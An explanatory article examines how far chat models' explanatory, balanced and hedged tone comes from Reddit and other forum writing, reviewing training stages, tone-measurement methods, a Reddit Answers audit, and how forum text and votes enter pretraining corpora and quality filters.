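# The "Reddit voice": how far the tone of chat models comes from forum writing

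## What the "Reddit voice" claim says, and how a chat model is trained

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models (LLMs) trained to answer people in conversation. They all tend to explain, present more than one side and qualify what they say. "Reddit voice" is an informal name for the idea that they learned this manner from Reddit, where users post, reply and vote on one another's contributions, and from similar sites such as Stack Exchange and Quora. Developers have trained models on forum data, meaning posts, replies and votes from these sites.

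Two invented replies show the manner and its opposite. Someone asks why their washing machine smells musty. A forum user might write, "Had this with my last machine. It's the rubber seal. Wipe it out with vinegar, run it empty on the hottest setting, then leave the door open after every wash. Mine stopped smelling in two days." A chat model might write, "A musty smell usually comes from mould and detergent residue, which build up when the drum stays damp. A hot empty cycle with a commercial cleaner is the simplest fix; white vinegar is cheaper, but it may wear down rubber parts over time. If the smell comes back, the drain hose might be the cause, so it could be worth checking that too."

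The chat tone consists of explaining, balancing and hedging, and the chat model's reply does all three. It explains by giving the mechanism before the remedy, balances by weighing cleaner against vinegar, and hedges four times in three sentences. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "it depends". A certainty marker is a word that strengthens a claim, such as "always" or "definitely". The forum user's "It's the rubber seal" contains neither.

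The forum reply instead contains personal testimony, which chat models tend to drop even when they are summarising forum comments. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that words like "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in quoted Reddit comments, but only 0.06% in the answers that Reddit's own AI search tool generated from them. The invented pair exaggerates the contrast, because a long Stack Exchange answer can include several paragraphs of explanation and caveats, and a chat model will be curt if the user asks it to be.

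### Register, and why "delve" is a different matter

In linguistics, a register is the way of writing typical of a situation, such as a forum reply, a news report or a textbook chapter. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues explain in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) that purpose, audience and medium shape a register, and that some features are frequent in it because the situation demands them. Linguists use "style" for the language habits of one person, such as Shakespeare, or of a group. Yang and Carpuat make this distinction in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) and stress that the features of a register are functional.

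The washing machine replies fit that description. On a forum, "Had this with my last machine" serves as a credential for an anonymous stranger who has few others to offer. A chat model has no washing machine, cannot see the reader's, and has to cover the likely cases in one answer. A forum spreads those cases over a thread, where one user recommends vinegar and the next warns that it ruins the seals. Some explaining and balancing would therefore suit a chat model whatever text its developers had used, so the tone alone is not enough to show that it came from forums.

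The chat tone is also a default that users can change. With a neutral prompt, the models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) wrote about as formally as they did for news or school contexts, and hedged more than in either. (The hedge count used a list of 133 words. Such lists are easy to apply but can count words that aren't hedges, such as "may" in "guests may park here", which grants permission.) In the linguistics blog post *The Stylistics of ChatGPT* (2025), Ace Linguist recalls that early ChatGPT always sounded like a helpful authority, but by mid-2025 it would answer a casual user casually.

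Much of the popular talk about AI writing concerns single verbal habits, such as the word "delve" or the construction "it's not X, it's Y". Each habit can have its own origin. Ace Linguist traces most of the words ChatGPT is known for overusing, "realm" among them, to business and other formal writing, but traces "gremlin" to the blogging site Tumblr. A habit can also be common in one register and nearly absent in another. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted the "not X but Y" family of constructions in texts from three Claude models and in human texts of the same genres. In speeches the models used it 33.5 times per ten thousand words, against 14.9 for human orators. In informal question-and-answer writing they used it 1.3 times, against 8.2 in highly voted Stack Exchange answers. These figures are only suggestive, because the samples were small and neither gap would remain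 statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. But if they are roughly right, a reader who spots the construction learns little about the chat tone.

Some Reddit users have made the same point. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on their list of signs that ChatGPT wrote a text, including a generally formal style. Several of the users warned against attributing a text to ChatGPT because of individual words, since people must have used those words for them to be in the training data.

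### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model processes a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to lower $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To do well at this on a mixed corpus, a model has to learn many registers and the cues that signal each one. It learns to predict more forum writing after a few lines that look like a Reddit thread, and legal prose after a few lines of a court judgment. Forum data could shape the tone at this stage through its quantity, or because forums are where an answer most often follows a question.

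A model that has only gone through pretraining is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the washing machine question, it might produce a reply, a second post with the same complaint, or five more questions about laundry. Nieth and colleagues left base models out of their comparison because such models tend not to follow instructions. Base models are still valuable for studying the origin of the chat tone, because they show the effect of pretraining text before a model is trained to be an assistant. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because a base model takes its register from whatever text comes before. A researcher will tend to get forum prose back from a question formatted like a forum post, but not from one formatted like an encyclopedia entry.

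Chat training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests and good answers, written by hired writers or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns to imitate their tone directly. If the example answers open with an explanation and end with a caveat, the model learns to answer that way. Forum data can also enter here, when developers pick well-rated forum answers as examples.

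Preference training works with comparisons instead of examples. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

They then train the chat model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims for the same result by training the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

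A small preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model this way. If training fully reaches its target, the odds of answer $A$ against answer $B$ are multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. In an invented example, raters prefer a balanced answer to a blunt one 60% of the time, so $e^{r_A - r_B} = 1.5$. Before preference training, the model gives the balanced answer 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model then gives the balanced answer about 86% of the time. Real training stops short of its target, and the model has far more than two possible answers, but a mild majority preference can still come to decide nearly every answer.

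The same formula also limits what preference training can do. It multiplies probabilities that the model already has, so an answer that the model would never have produced stays at zero. Preference training therefore chooses among options that earlier training supplied. This makes it hard to trace the tone to one source, since forums could have supplied a manner that raters then selected.

Developers also write rules for how their models should answer. They use the rules to pick example answers, to guide raters, or to instruct the model at the start of each conversation.

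### Who makes the claim, and in what words

The strong form of the claim is that forums are the main source of the chat tone, so a model trained without forum data would lack most of the explaining, balancing and hedging. The weak form is that forums are one source among several, and that without them the tone would be somewhat different or fainter. The weak form is hard to deny, so it is not very informative. The more interesting question is how far the evidence supports the strong form.

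Ben Smith, editor-in-chief of the news outlet Semafor, came close to the strong form of the claim in a podcast recorded in June 2026, when he said, "I think the language of LLMs is largely the language of Reddit." His guest was Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Huffman supported the claim by recalling that OpenAI's last public research paper had put Reddit at about a third of the training set. He placed that paper at the stage of GPT-2 or GPT-3, before ChatGPT, and acknowledged that no company had disclosed anything comparable since. Even if he remembered the figure correctly, a third of the pretraining text doesn't imply a third of the tone, as the arithmetic of preference training shows.

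Huffman also has a financial interest in promoting Reddit's data, which the company licenses to Google and OpenAI. PPC Land reports that Reddit took in $36 million from data licensing in a single quarter. At another event, he said that LLMs "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit (Search Engine Journal, *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*). This is a large claim about what the models can do, but it is vague about how they write.

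Reddit's lawyers have been more careful. The company's 2025 complaint against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that Claude became one of the most advanced chatbots "based in part on the use of Reddit content", as quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. This is the weak form of the claim, and again it is only loosely about tone, since the complaint praises Claude for letting users steer the style and length of a conversation. Fortune (2025), reporting on the lawsuit, named Reddit alongside Wikipedia as a source that can teach an assistant "the patterns of human language".

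Others attach the claim to particular qualities, but they disagree about which. *Reddit Is Training The Robots*, a podcast page from the trade publication AdExchanger, says Reddit gives models "colloquial speech and unvarnished opinions". An anonymous blog post titled *AI Sycophancy Was Distilled From Reddit Millennial Safetyism* blames Reddit's users for nearly the opposite, the soothing agreeableness of chatbots. It supports this with tables of the site's demographics but gives no evidence about any model's training or output. None of these remarks singles out explaining, balancing or hedging, and none uses the phrase "Reddit voice". The phrase comes from popular usage and has no fixed scholarly definition, so people can apply it to a blunt reply as easily as to a mild one.

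Huffman's own observations are hard to reconcile with the strong form. He told the podcast that Reddit captures natural speech, unlike a book or an encyclopedia entry, but the chat model's washing machine answer is closer to the encyclopedia entry. He also said that Reddit's users recognise machine-written posts by their patterns and vote them down. If the models' default register were Reddit's, those users would have less to recognise. Researchers who want a model to pass as a Reddit user also seem to expect its default register to differ from Reddit's. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used a prompt that told the model it did not use Reddit "to help others or as an assistant" and asked for some typos. None of these observations is a measurement, and they don't rule out the weak form, because a model could learn to explain from forums and lose the forum's roughness later.

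The rival account is that chat training, developers' rules and text from earlier chatbots produced the tone. In *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, the blogger Sean Goedecke offers a version of this account for ChatGPT's punchier habits. He suspects raters who like punchy answers, lab staff who judge prose poorly and the pursuit of high scores on chatbot rankings, but he also lists "some awkward consequence of the training data" as a possible cause.

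The strong claim predicts that base models, which have had no chat training, will already give explanatory, balanced and hedged answers, and that removing forum data from pretraining will weaken this tone. The rival account predicts that base models will mostly lack the tone, and that new example answers or new raters will change it even if the pretraining text stays the same.

If a recent model has the chat tone before chat training, that is no longer clear evidence that the tone came from forums. A base model whose training data includes web pages from after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 could have learned the tone from chatbot text, even if that text was in a Reddit thread. Huffman says the most common AI-written material on Reddit comes from ordinary users who paste in a chatbot's text, and Nieth and colleagues restricted their human samples to writing from before ChatGPT's release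 to keep such text out.

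## How tone is measured, and how closely chatbot answers resemble forum answers

Testing these predictions requires measuring tone numerically. A computer can look for explaining and hedging by counting single words, such as "because" and "might". Balancing is harder to count, because a writer can weigh two options without using any particular word. Researchers also count grammatical features, compare the spread of styles in collections of texts, and use the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text.

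### Counting words

A common tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionary sorts words into categories such as first-person singular ("I", "my"), cause ("because") and certainty ("always"). For each category, it computes

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{words in the category}}{\text{all words in the text}}.$$

The forum reply about the washing machine has 36 words, two of them first-person ("my" and "mine"), so its first-person rate is 5.6%. The chat model's reply has 63 words and no first-person words, but its four hedges ("usually", "may", "might" and "could") give it a hedging rate of 6.3%. One more "my" would raise the forum reply's first-person rate to about 8%. Because rates from such short texts are unstable, researchers average over hundreds or thousands of texts. Like other word lists, LIWC ignores context.

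Formality is hard to measure with a word list, so many studies use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score a text from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal). *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a study of AI search tools, analysed 33,000 answers with both a formality classifier and the word lists for 73 LIWC categories.

A gap between two averages is hard to interpret without knowing how much individual texts vary. Cohen's $d$ expresses the gap in units of that variation:

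$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{2}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the averages of the two groups, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A larger percentage difference doesn't always mean a larger $d$. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, words about anxiety were more than twice as common in the answers from Reddit's AI search tool as in the comments it quoted, with a $d$ of 0.54. Formality was 26% higher in the answers, with a $d$ of 0.80.

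### Reddit comments against three AI answers

That September 2026 audit is the most direct comparison of forum answers with chatbot answers. It examined Reddit Answers, a tool that retrieves posts from across Reddit, picks comments to quote and writes a single answer around them. The researchers took a year of posts from 20 communities that give advice on money, health, law, relationships and similar matters. They used a language model to condense the posts into 10,000 short questions and put each question to Reddit Answers three times. They then downloaded the threads behind the 30,000 answers, a total of 14.68 million comments.

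For 1,000 of the questions, 50 from each community, they measured the tone of the quoted comments and of three AI answers. One answer came from Reddit Answers and the others from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which both had to search the web before answering. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, so its results are only of historical interest. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The table below shows the averages. Every row except formality gives a share of all words.

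| | Quoted comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Past-tense focus | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Causal words | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Hedges | 4.0% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Certainty markers | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Formality (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The largest difference is that chatbot answers contain much less personal testimony. For first-person singular words, $d$ is −1.93 in Reddit Answers, −1.77 in GPT-4o-mini and −1.32 in GPT-5. Reddit Answers uses these words least, even though its source material consists of people's experiences. The past tense is also less common, as one would expect if "mine stopped smelling in two days" becomes "this usually removes the smell".

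All three systems also use more causal words, a crude measure of how much they explain. The difference is large for GPT-4o-mini ($d$ = 1.17) and GPT-5 (0.94) and modest for Reddit Answers (0.36). The audit does not measure balancing.

The models come closest to the forum in hedging. Reddit Answers hedges somewhat more than the comments and GPT-4o-mini somewhat less, while GPT-5's rate is not statistically distinguishable from that of the comments. But GPT-5 uses about 40% fewer certainty markers than the comments do. The quoted comments contain $0.040 / 0.015 \approx 2.7$ hedges for each certainty marker, and GPT-5's answers contain $0.041 / 0.009 \approx 4.6$. Both ratios are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages. GPT-5 may therefore sound more cautious than a Reddit user because it uses words like "definitely" less often, even though it uses words like "maybe" about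 as often.

The similar rate of hedging in chatbot and forum answers somewhat supports the Reddit voice claim. Good forum answers contain plenty of hedging, so a model could have learned to hedge from them. The similarity doesn't show that it did, since any careful adviser hedges on medical and legal questions.

Chat models differ in whether they are more or less formal than the Reddit comments, even when the same company made them. GPT-4o-mini is far more formal than the comments ($d$ = 1.31), while GPT-5 is less formal ($d$ = −0.58).

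Across all the test conditions, 18 of the two GPT models' 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit, so the models were not copying the tone of Reddit pages they had just retrieved. They cited official sites, such as those of the UK's National Health Service and the US tax authority, much more often, and some of the tone of those sites may have carried over into the answers.

A more serious problem with the baseline is that the quoted comments are not typical of Reddit. The median quoted comment had a higher score than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the comments that the tool did not quote. Within a thread, each extra standard deviation of formality raised a comment's odds of selection by 49%, and each extra standard deviation of personal experience lowered them by 21%. The average Reddit comment is therefore probably more personal and less formal than the first column of the table suggests.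 If so, the models' drop in first-person writing relative to Reddit is even larger, but GPT-5's formality could be close to Reddit's average. The hedging figures are more reliable, because hedges and certainty markers were not associated with selection among comments that replied directly to the original post.

In the same data, formal Reddit comments tended to score higher within a thread, and comments with more personal experience or positive emotion tended to score lower. Toxic comments and those with negative emotion scored very slightly higher. Higher-scoring comments were therefore closer to the chat tone in formality and impersonality, but slightly further from it in toxicity, which is far lower in all three AI systems than in the comments. These are correlations, and voters may not be rewarding formality itself. A comment that answers the question directly may be both more useful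 and more formal than a joke or a word of sympathy.

### Counting grammar

Word lists leave out most of grammar. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a method called multidimensional analysis, which covers 67 features of English, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and abstract nouns like "removal". The analyst counts how often each feature occurs for a given length of text and standardises the result,

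$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the rate of feature $j$ in the text, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its average and standard deviation in a reference collection. The features then add up to a score,

$$D = \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

Biber derived the weights $w_j$ from how features rise and fall together across 23 registers. Each group of features that move together forms a dimension.

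The most useful dimension for measuring chat tone runs from "involved" writing, which resembles conversation, to "informational" writing, which resembles an encyclopedia entry. Nieth and colleagues reproduce weights of +0.90 for contractions and −0.80 for nouns. If the frequency of contractions in a text is one standard deviation above average and that of nouns is one below, these two features add $0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70$ to its score, which puts it towards the involved end.

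Hedges also belong to the involved end, along with first-person pronouns and the verbs "may", "might" and "could". People tend to hedge in the same texts in which they write "I" and "don't". Chat models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 kept the hedges of the Reddit comments but used 72% fewer first-person singular words. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, models used five to ten times as many contractions in a Reddit or video blog context as with a neutral prompt, but they hedged most with the neutral prompt.

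This counts against the strong form of the Reddit voice claim. If forum writing alone had set the tone, we would expect the hedges to appear with the "I" and the "don't". But chat training may have removed the personal parts later. The hedges may also differ in kind, since Biber's list consists of conversational phrases such as "sort of" and "maybe", while a chat model may use "it depends" more often.

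The move towards impersonal, noun-heavy prose also occurs outside forums. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, 14% more nouns and a third more adjectives. Models that edited an existing draft cut its pronouns by 31% to 56%, even when told to make minimal changes.

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how much ChatGPT changes its grammar from one register to another. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 in November 2023, so their result describes an old model. They collected 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries and had ChatGPT write on the same topics. They then measured the frequency of 27 function words, such as "the", "not" and "that", and placed the texts on a scale using the combination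 of frequencies that varied most among them. The human essays were clearly separate from the human Wikipedia entries on this scale. When the prompt asked for 1,000 words, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries were statistically indistinguishable, and both were closer to the human Wikipedia entries than to the human essays. A plainer prompt, without the word count or the instruction to pretend to be a student, produced a wider gap between ChatGPT's essays and entries, but the gap was still narrower than in the human writing.

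By default, the early chat model in the study wrote more like an encyclopedia than like a student arguing a case. The study included no forum writing, so it doesn't show how far that default style was from a good Reddit answer.

### Comparing whole collections

Two quite different collections of texts can have the same averages. Suppose half of a forum's users write very short sentences and half write very long ones, while a model always writes sentences of medium length. The average lengths can then be equal, which makes $d$ zero, although no one on the forum writes sentences of medium length.

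Nieth and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect such differences. They turned each text into a list of its 67 standardised Biber features and computed the similarity of any two texts $x$ and $y$ as

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2h^2}.$$

The similarity is 1 for two texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by $h$. With bars for averages over all pairs, the distance between the human and model collections is

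$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{\text{human, human}} + \bar{k}_{\text{model, model}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{human, model}}.$$

If the short-sentence users in the invented forum are at −1, the long-sentence users at +1 and the model at 0, with $h = 1$, the average similarity is 0.57 among the humans, 1 among the model's texts and 0.61 between the two groups. The result is $0.57 + 1 - 1.22 = 0.35$, so MMD detects a difference that Cohen's $d$ misses.

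The researchers applied this measure to seven open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, BBC-style news and stories for Reddit's WritingPrompts community, basing each text on a description of a real human one. Two random samples of 600 human texts from the same register differ by at most about 0.0025, and every model differed from the human writing by more than that in every register. The gap was many times larger for conversation than for wikiHow instructions.

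Showing a model up to three human examples brought its writing closer to the human texts in some cases, but usually not by much. All the models used longer words than people in all five registers, and nearly all used more abstract nouns. Their texts also differed less from one another than the human texts did, in every register except conversation. Chat models thus seem to have both a narrower range within a register and the weaker contrast between registers that Dentella's team observed in ChatGPT-3.5.

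MMD measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so it can't show by itself that a model is too explanatory or too cautious. The Reddit texts here are also fiction, which limits what we can conclude from them about forum answers. The researchers also started every reply with the words "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have made the models sound more like assistants.

### Scoring a text by who might say it

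Another approach uses a language model as the measuring instrument. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, asked whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". Their score for human-like tone, HUMT, is

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}.$$

The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "Hello!" gets a positive score because in GPT-2's training data people say hello far more often than things do. A string of computer code gets a negative score. SOCIOT, a family of related scores, uses the same formula with other phrases. It measures social closeness, for example, by comparing "My friend said" with "The stranger said", and status by comparing verbs such as "demanded" and "asked".

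Human judgements broadly supported the scores. Four annotators labelled texts as human-like or not, with substantial agreement, and the texts they called human-like had higher HUMT scores on average. High scores correlated with "I", other pronouns and warm language, and low scores with long words and analytical prose. HUMT therefore overlaps considerably with Biber's scale from involved to informational language.

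Chat models' answers scored as less personal than people's answers to the same prompts, but more personal than a broad sample of web pages. Both gaps were small, at most about 4%, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues also examined five preference datasets, including Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit users' votes on real comments. They found that people on the whole preferred the less human-like of two replies. This finding agrees with the Reddit Answers audit, where voters tended to mark down personal experience.

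HUMT has limits as a measure of chat tone. It depends on GPT-2's learned associations between speakers and what they say. It also uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so a cheerful "Happy to help!" at the start affects the score but a paragraph of caveats at the end doesn't.

### When a chat model writes for a forum

A model could write like a Reddit user when asked and still have a different default tone. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, using about 3,700 Reddit posts and 1,100 sets of YouTube captions. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and had them write the rest. They compared the results with the human originals on 94 measures, including Biber's 67 linguistic features.

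The models adapted only slightly, and explicitly telling them to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening made little difference. In a further test with Gemma alone, extending the opening from 20 words to 80 barely brought the style closer. Gemma and GPT-5 also wrote about twice as much as the human authors. The study was mainly about social class, and when the prompt said that the writer was from a lower or upper socioeconomic group, the models often exaggerated the differences between the groups or reversed them. The researchers inferred class from a community's topics, such as frugality or sailing, which are a rough guide to its members' incomes.

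This is a little surprising, since pretraining teaches models to continue a text in the same style. Chat training may have weakened that skill, though only a comparison with base models could confirm this.

Google's Gemini did better on formality in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), where it wrote comments in place of real users. It matched the formality of formal comments in 86% to 88% of cases, depending on the prompt. The average across all levels of formality was about 68%, so it did worse on the informal comments that are more typical of Reddit. Its comments also expressed more anger and less joy than those of the people it was imitating.

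On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, models write for one another. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared its posts and comments with Reddit's. First-person singular words were 72% rarer in Moltbook posts and 49% rarer in comments. Hedges were 16% to 47% rarer, certainty markers 20% to 43% rarer and polite expressions about 70% rarer. The Reddit Answers audit also found fewer first-person singular words, but it did not find less hedging. The agents and topics differ from those in the audit, so the setting may not be the only cause of this contrast. Still, hedging seems to be less a fixed trait of chat models than a response to people asking for advice.

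### How comparisons go wrong

Different word lists give different rates for the same feature of tone, such as hedging. With the neutral prompt in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, hedges peaked at 1.81% of words, on questions about life expectancy. In the Reddit Answers audit, every system had a hedging rate of at least 3.2%. The two projects counted different words, so these figures don't show that the audit's models were about twice as cautious. Rates are comparable only within a study that applies one list to all its texts.

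Even a single list can be less accurate on human text than on model text. Boggia checked an Italian version of his detector for the "not X but Y" construction against human judgement. In model text, 82% of its hits were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text, because people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. The English detector may have a similar flaw. If it had exactly the same error rates, the figures for informal question-and-answer writing would fall from 8.2 to about 1.4 per ten thousand words for people and from 1.3 to about 1.1 for the Claude models, nearly closing the gap. In speeches, the gap would widen, because the figure for people would fall from 14.9 to about 2.5 and the figure for the models from 33.5 to about 27.

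This correction is only illustrative. It does not account for the genuine cases that the detector missed, which were about half of them in the check. And only 26 of the 206 Italian passages came from models, according to *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026).

Differences in length complicate comparisons of tone. Longer texts repeat more words, so measures of vocabulary variety fall as length increases, whoever the author is. Nieth and colleagues avoided this by cutting every text to roughly 400 words. Rates per word hide differences in length. If a chatbot's answer is twice as long as a forum comment and has the same hedging rate, it contains twice as many hedges, and a reader may notice the number more than the rate. Length also varies between chat products. In *Answer Bubbles*, answers from GPT with web search were 69% longer than Google's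 AI Overviews.

Topic affects how both people and models write. HUMT scores for greetings, for instance, were very different from those for questions about religion or politics. The Reddit Answers audit controls for topic by comparing answers to the same question. Prompts are harder to control, as the two sets of ChatGPT essays showed. In the MMD study, however, five differently worded prompts for conversation changed the models' distances from human writing but not their ranking.

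The Reddit voice claim probably depends most on which forum comments serve as the baseline. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, measured an average formality of 0.40 for comments from online support communities and 0.62 for versions from a GPT model. Comments quoted by Reddit's search tool, Reddit Answers, averaged 0.65. The two projects may have used different classifiers, so their scales might not match. If the scales do match, GPT-5, at 0.54, is less formal than the comments Reddit Answers quoted but more formal than those from the support communities.

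## The view that forum writing and forum votes set the tone

GPT-5 hedges about as often as good Reddit answers do, so at least part of the chat tone could plausibly come from forums. But the resemblance means little unless the tone could get from forums into the model, and there are four documented ways it could. Developers have included forum text in pretraining corpora, used forum votes to choose which web pages go into a corpus, trained reward models on forum votes, and used forum answers as examples in instruction tuning.

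The case that forums set the tone of chat models is strongest if forum writing and forum votes work together. A model could learn from forum text how people answer questions, and votes could then favour the most explanatory answers at later stages of training. Even a modest amount of forum data would then have a large effect. But forum data can also give a model new topics or a question-and-answer format without changing its tone.

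### Forum text in the corpus

Because forums contain so many answered questions, the share of forum text in a corpus can understate its influence on a chat model. In an invented example, forum pages make up 5% of a corpus. Half of them contain a question followed by a direct answer, compared with 2% of all other pages. The share of question-and-answer pages that come from forums is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 57\%.$$

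In that corpus, a model would learn how to answer a bare question more from forums than from everything else combined.

Some older corpora contained far more than 5%. Google reported in 2022 that dialogue from public forums made up half of the pretraining data for LaMDA, its conversational model, and that social media conversations in many languages made up half of the data for PaLM, a general model from the same year. These figures are old, and "social media" may include much that is nothing like a forum answer. Developers have since disclosed less about their data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) noted that even companies that let anyone download their models usually describe the training data only in broad terms.

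The training data of open projects is easier to examine. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, included Reddit as a separate source in its first Dolma corpus, at about 3% of the tokens. Dolma 3, the corpus behind its OLMo 3 models of late 2025, has no separate Reddit source in its main pretraining mix. About three quarters of that mix is general web text, which still includes some forum pages, and most of the rest is scientific documents, code and mathematics. A later training stage adds quiz questions that a language model wrote from Reddit threads. OLMo 3 can learn what Reddit users know from these questions, but the wording is the other model's.

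Reddit's licensing deals are weaker evidence, because they show that developers want the data but don't show that it affects tone. Reddit announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May, and its stock-market filing that year put the total value of its data licensing contracts at $203 million. Developers may want the data for product recommendations, local knowledge or recent events, and both agreements also let the buyer show Reddit content in its own products.

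Of the four routes, forum text in the corpus is the most direct way to carry tone, because the model learns to predict the forum users' actual words. It might even explain balancing. If one user recommends vinegar and the next warns about the seals, a model that learns from the whole thread could learn to put both points in one answer. But threads also contain jokes, quarrels and personal testimony, which chat models mostly leave out. The forum account therefore needs something that selects the explanations, and votes might do that.

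### Pages that Reddit users linked to

OpenAI used Reddit votes to filter training data as early as 2019. For GPT-2, it wanted web pages that people had found worth reading, so it collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on users' up and down votes. The resulting corpus, WebText, contained about 8 million documents.

WebText consisted of the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions about them. Newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were among its most common sources. The votes influenced which subjects and sites GPT-2 learned from, but being linked on Reddit didn't make a news article more like a forum answer.

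This may also explain Huffman's recollection that Reddit made up about a third of an early OpenAI training set. GPT-2's corpus consisted entirely of pages linked from Reddit, and an enlarged version of WebText made up 22% of the training mix for GPT-3. If Huffman was thinking of one of these corpora, most of its text was written on other sites.

The influence of those votes spread further through quality filters, which are classifiers trained on examples of good text to decide which web pages enter a pretraining corpus. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the filters for PaLM and for the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, both used OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, for those examples. PaLM's filter also used Wikipedia and books. Reddit users voted on links to articles, and the classifiers selected pages similar to those articles, so little of a forum's tone is likely to survive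 the process.

### The filter built from ELI5 answers

A newer filter learns from Reddit users' own writing. Li and colleagues built it for DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a public project that compares ways of assembling training data. They started with 240 trillion tokens of web text from before 2023, removed spam and duplicates, and then trained the filter, a classifier, to choose among the remaining pages.

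Half of the good examples, 100,000 in all, came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The researchers paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, or the longest of these if there was a tie. They kept a pair only if the question's score was not negative, the answer had at least 5 karma and the thread had at least three comments. The other 100,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-written instructions and responses, mostly by GPT-4. The classifier also received 200,000 random web pages for contrast.

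The classifier, which uses a program called fastText, breaks a page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i},$$

where $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the words and pairs on the page, $w_g$ is the weight that the classifier has learned for each one, and $b$ is a constant. A word or pair gets a high weight if it helps to distinguish the good examples from the random pages. The result, $p$, is the estimated probability that a page belongs with the good examples. Li and colleagues ranked the pages by $p$ and kept the top 10%.

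They compared this filter with others by training 7-billion-parameter models on each version of the data. They scored each model by its average on 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy. The model scored 41.0 when the filter used ELI5 and OpenHermes as its good examples, 35.7 when it used Wikipedia and 34.7 when it used a successor to OpenWebText. A mixture of Wikipedia, the OpenWebText successor and books, similar to the examples OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the ELI5 and OpenHermes score to 38.7. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so the gains are not evidence about tone.

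The filter has nonetheless become influential. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the classifier for another large corpus. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) still call the filter widely used but criticise it for reducing the variety of the data. Votes on ELI5 answers have therefore helped to choose trillions of tokens of training text, most of which never appeared on Reddit.

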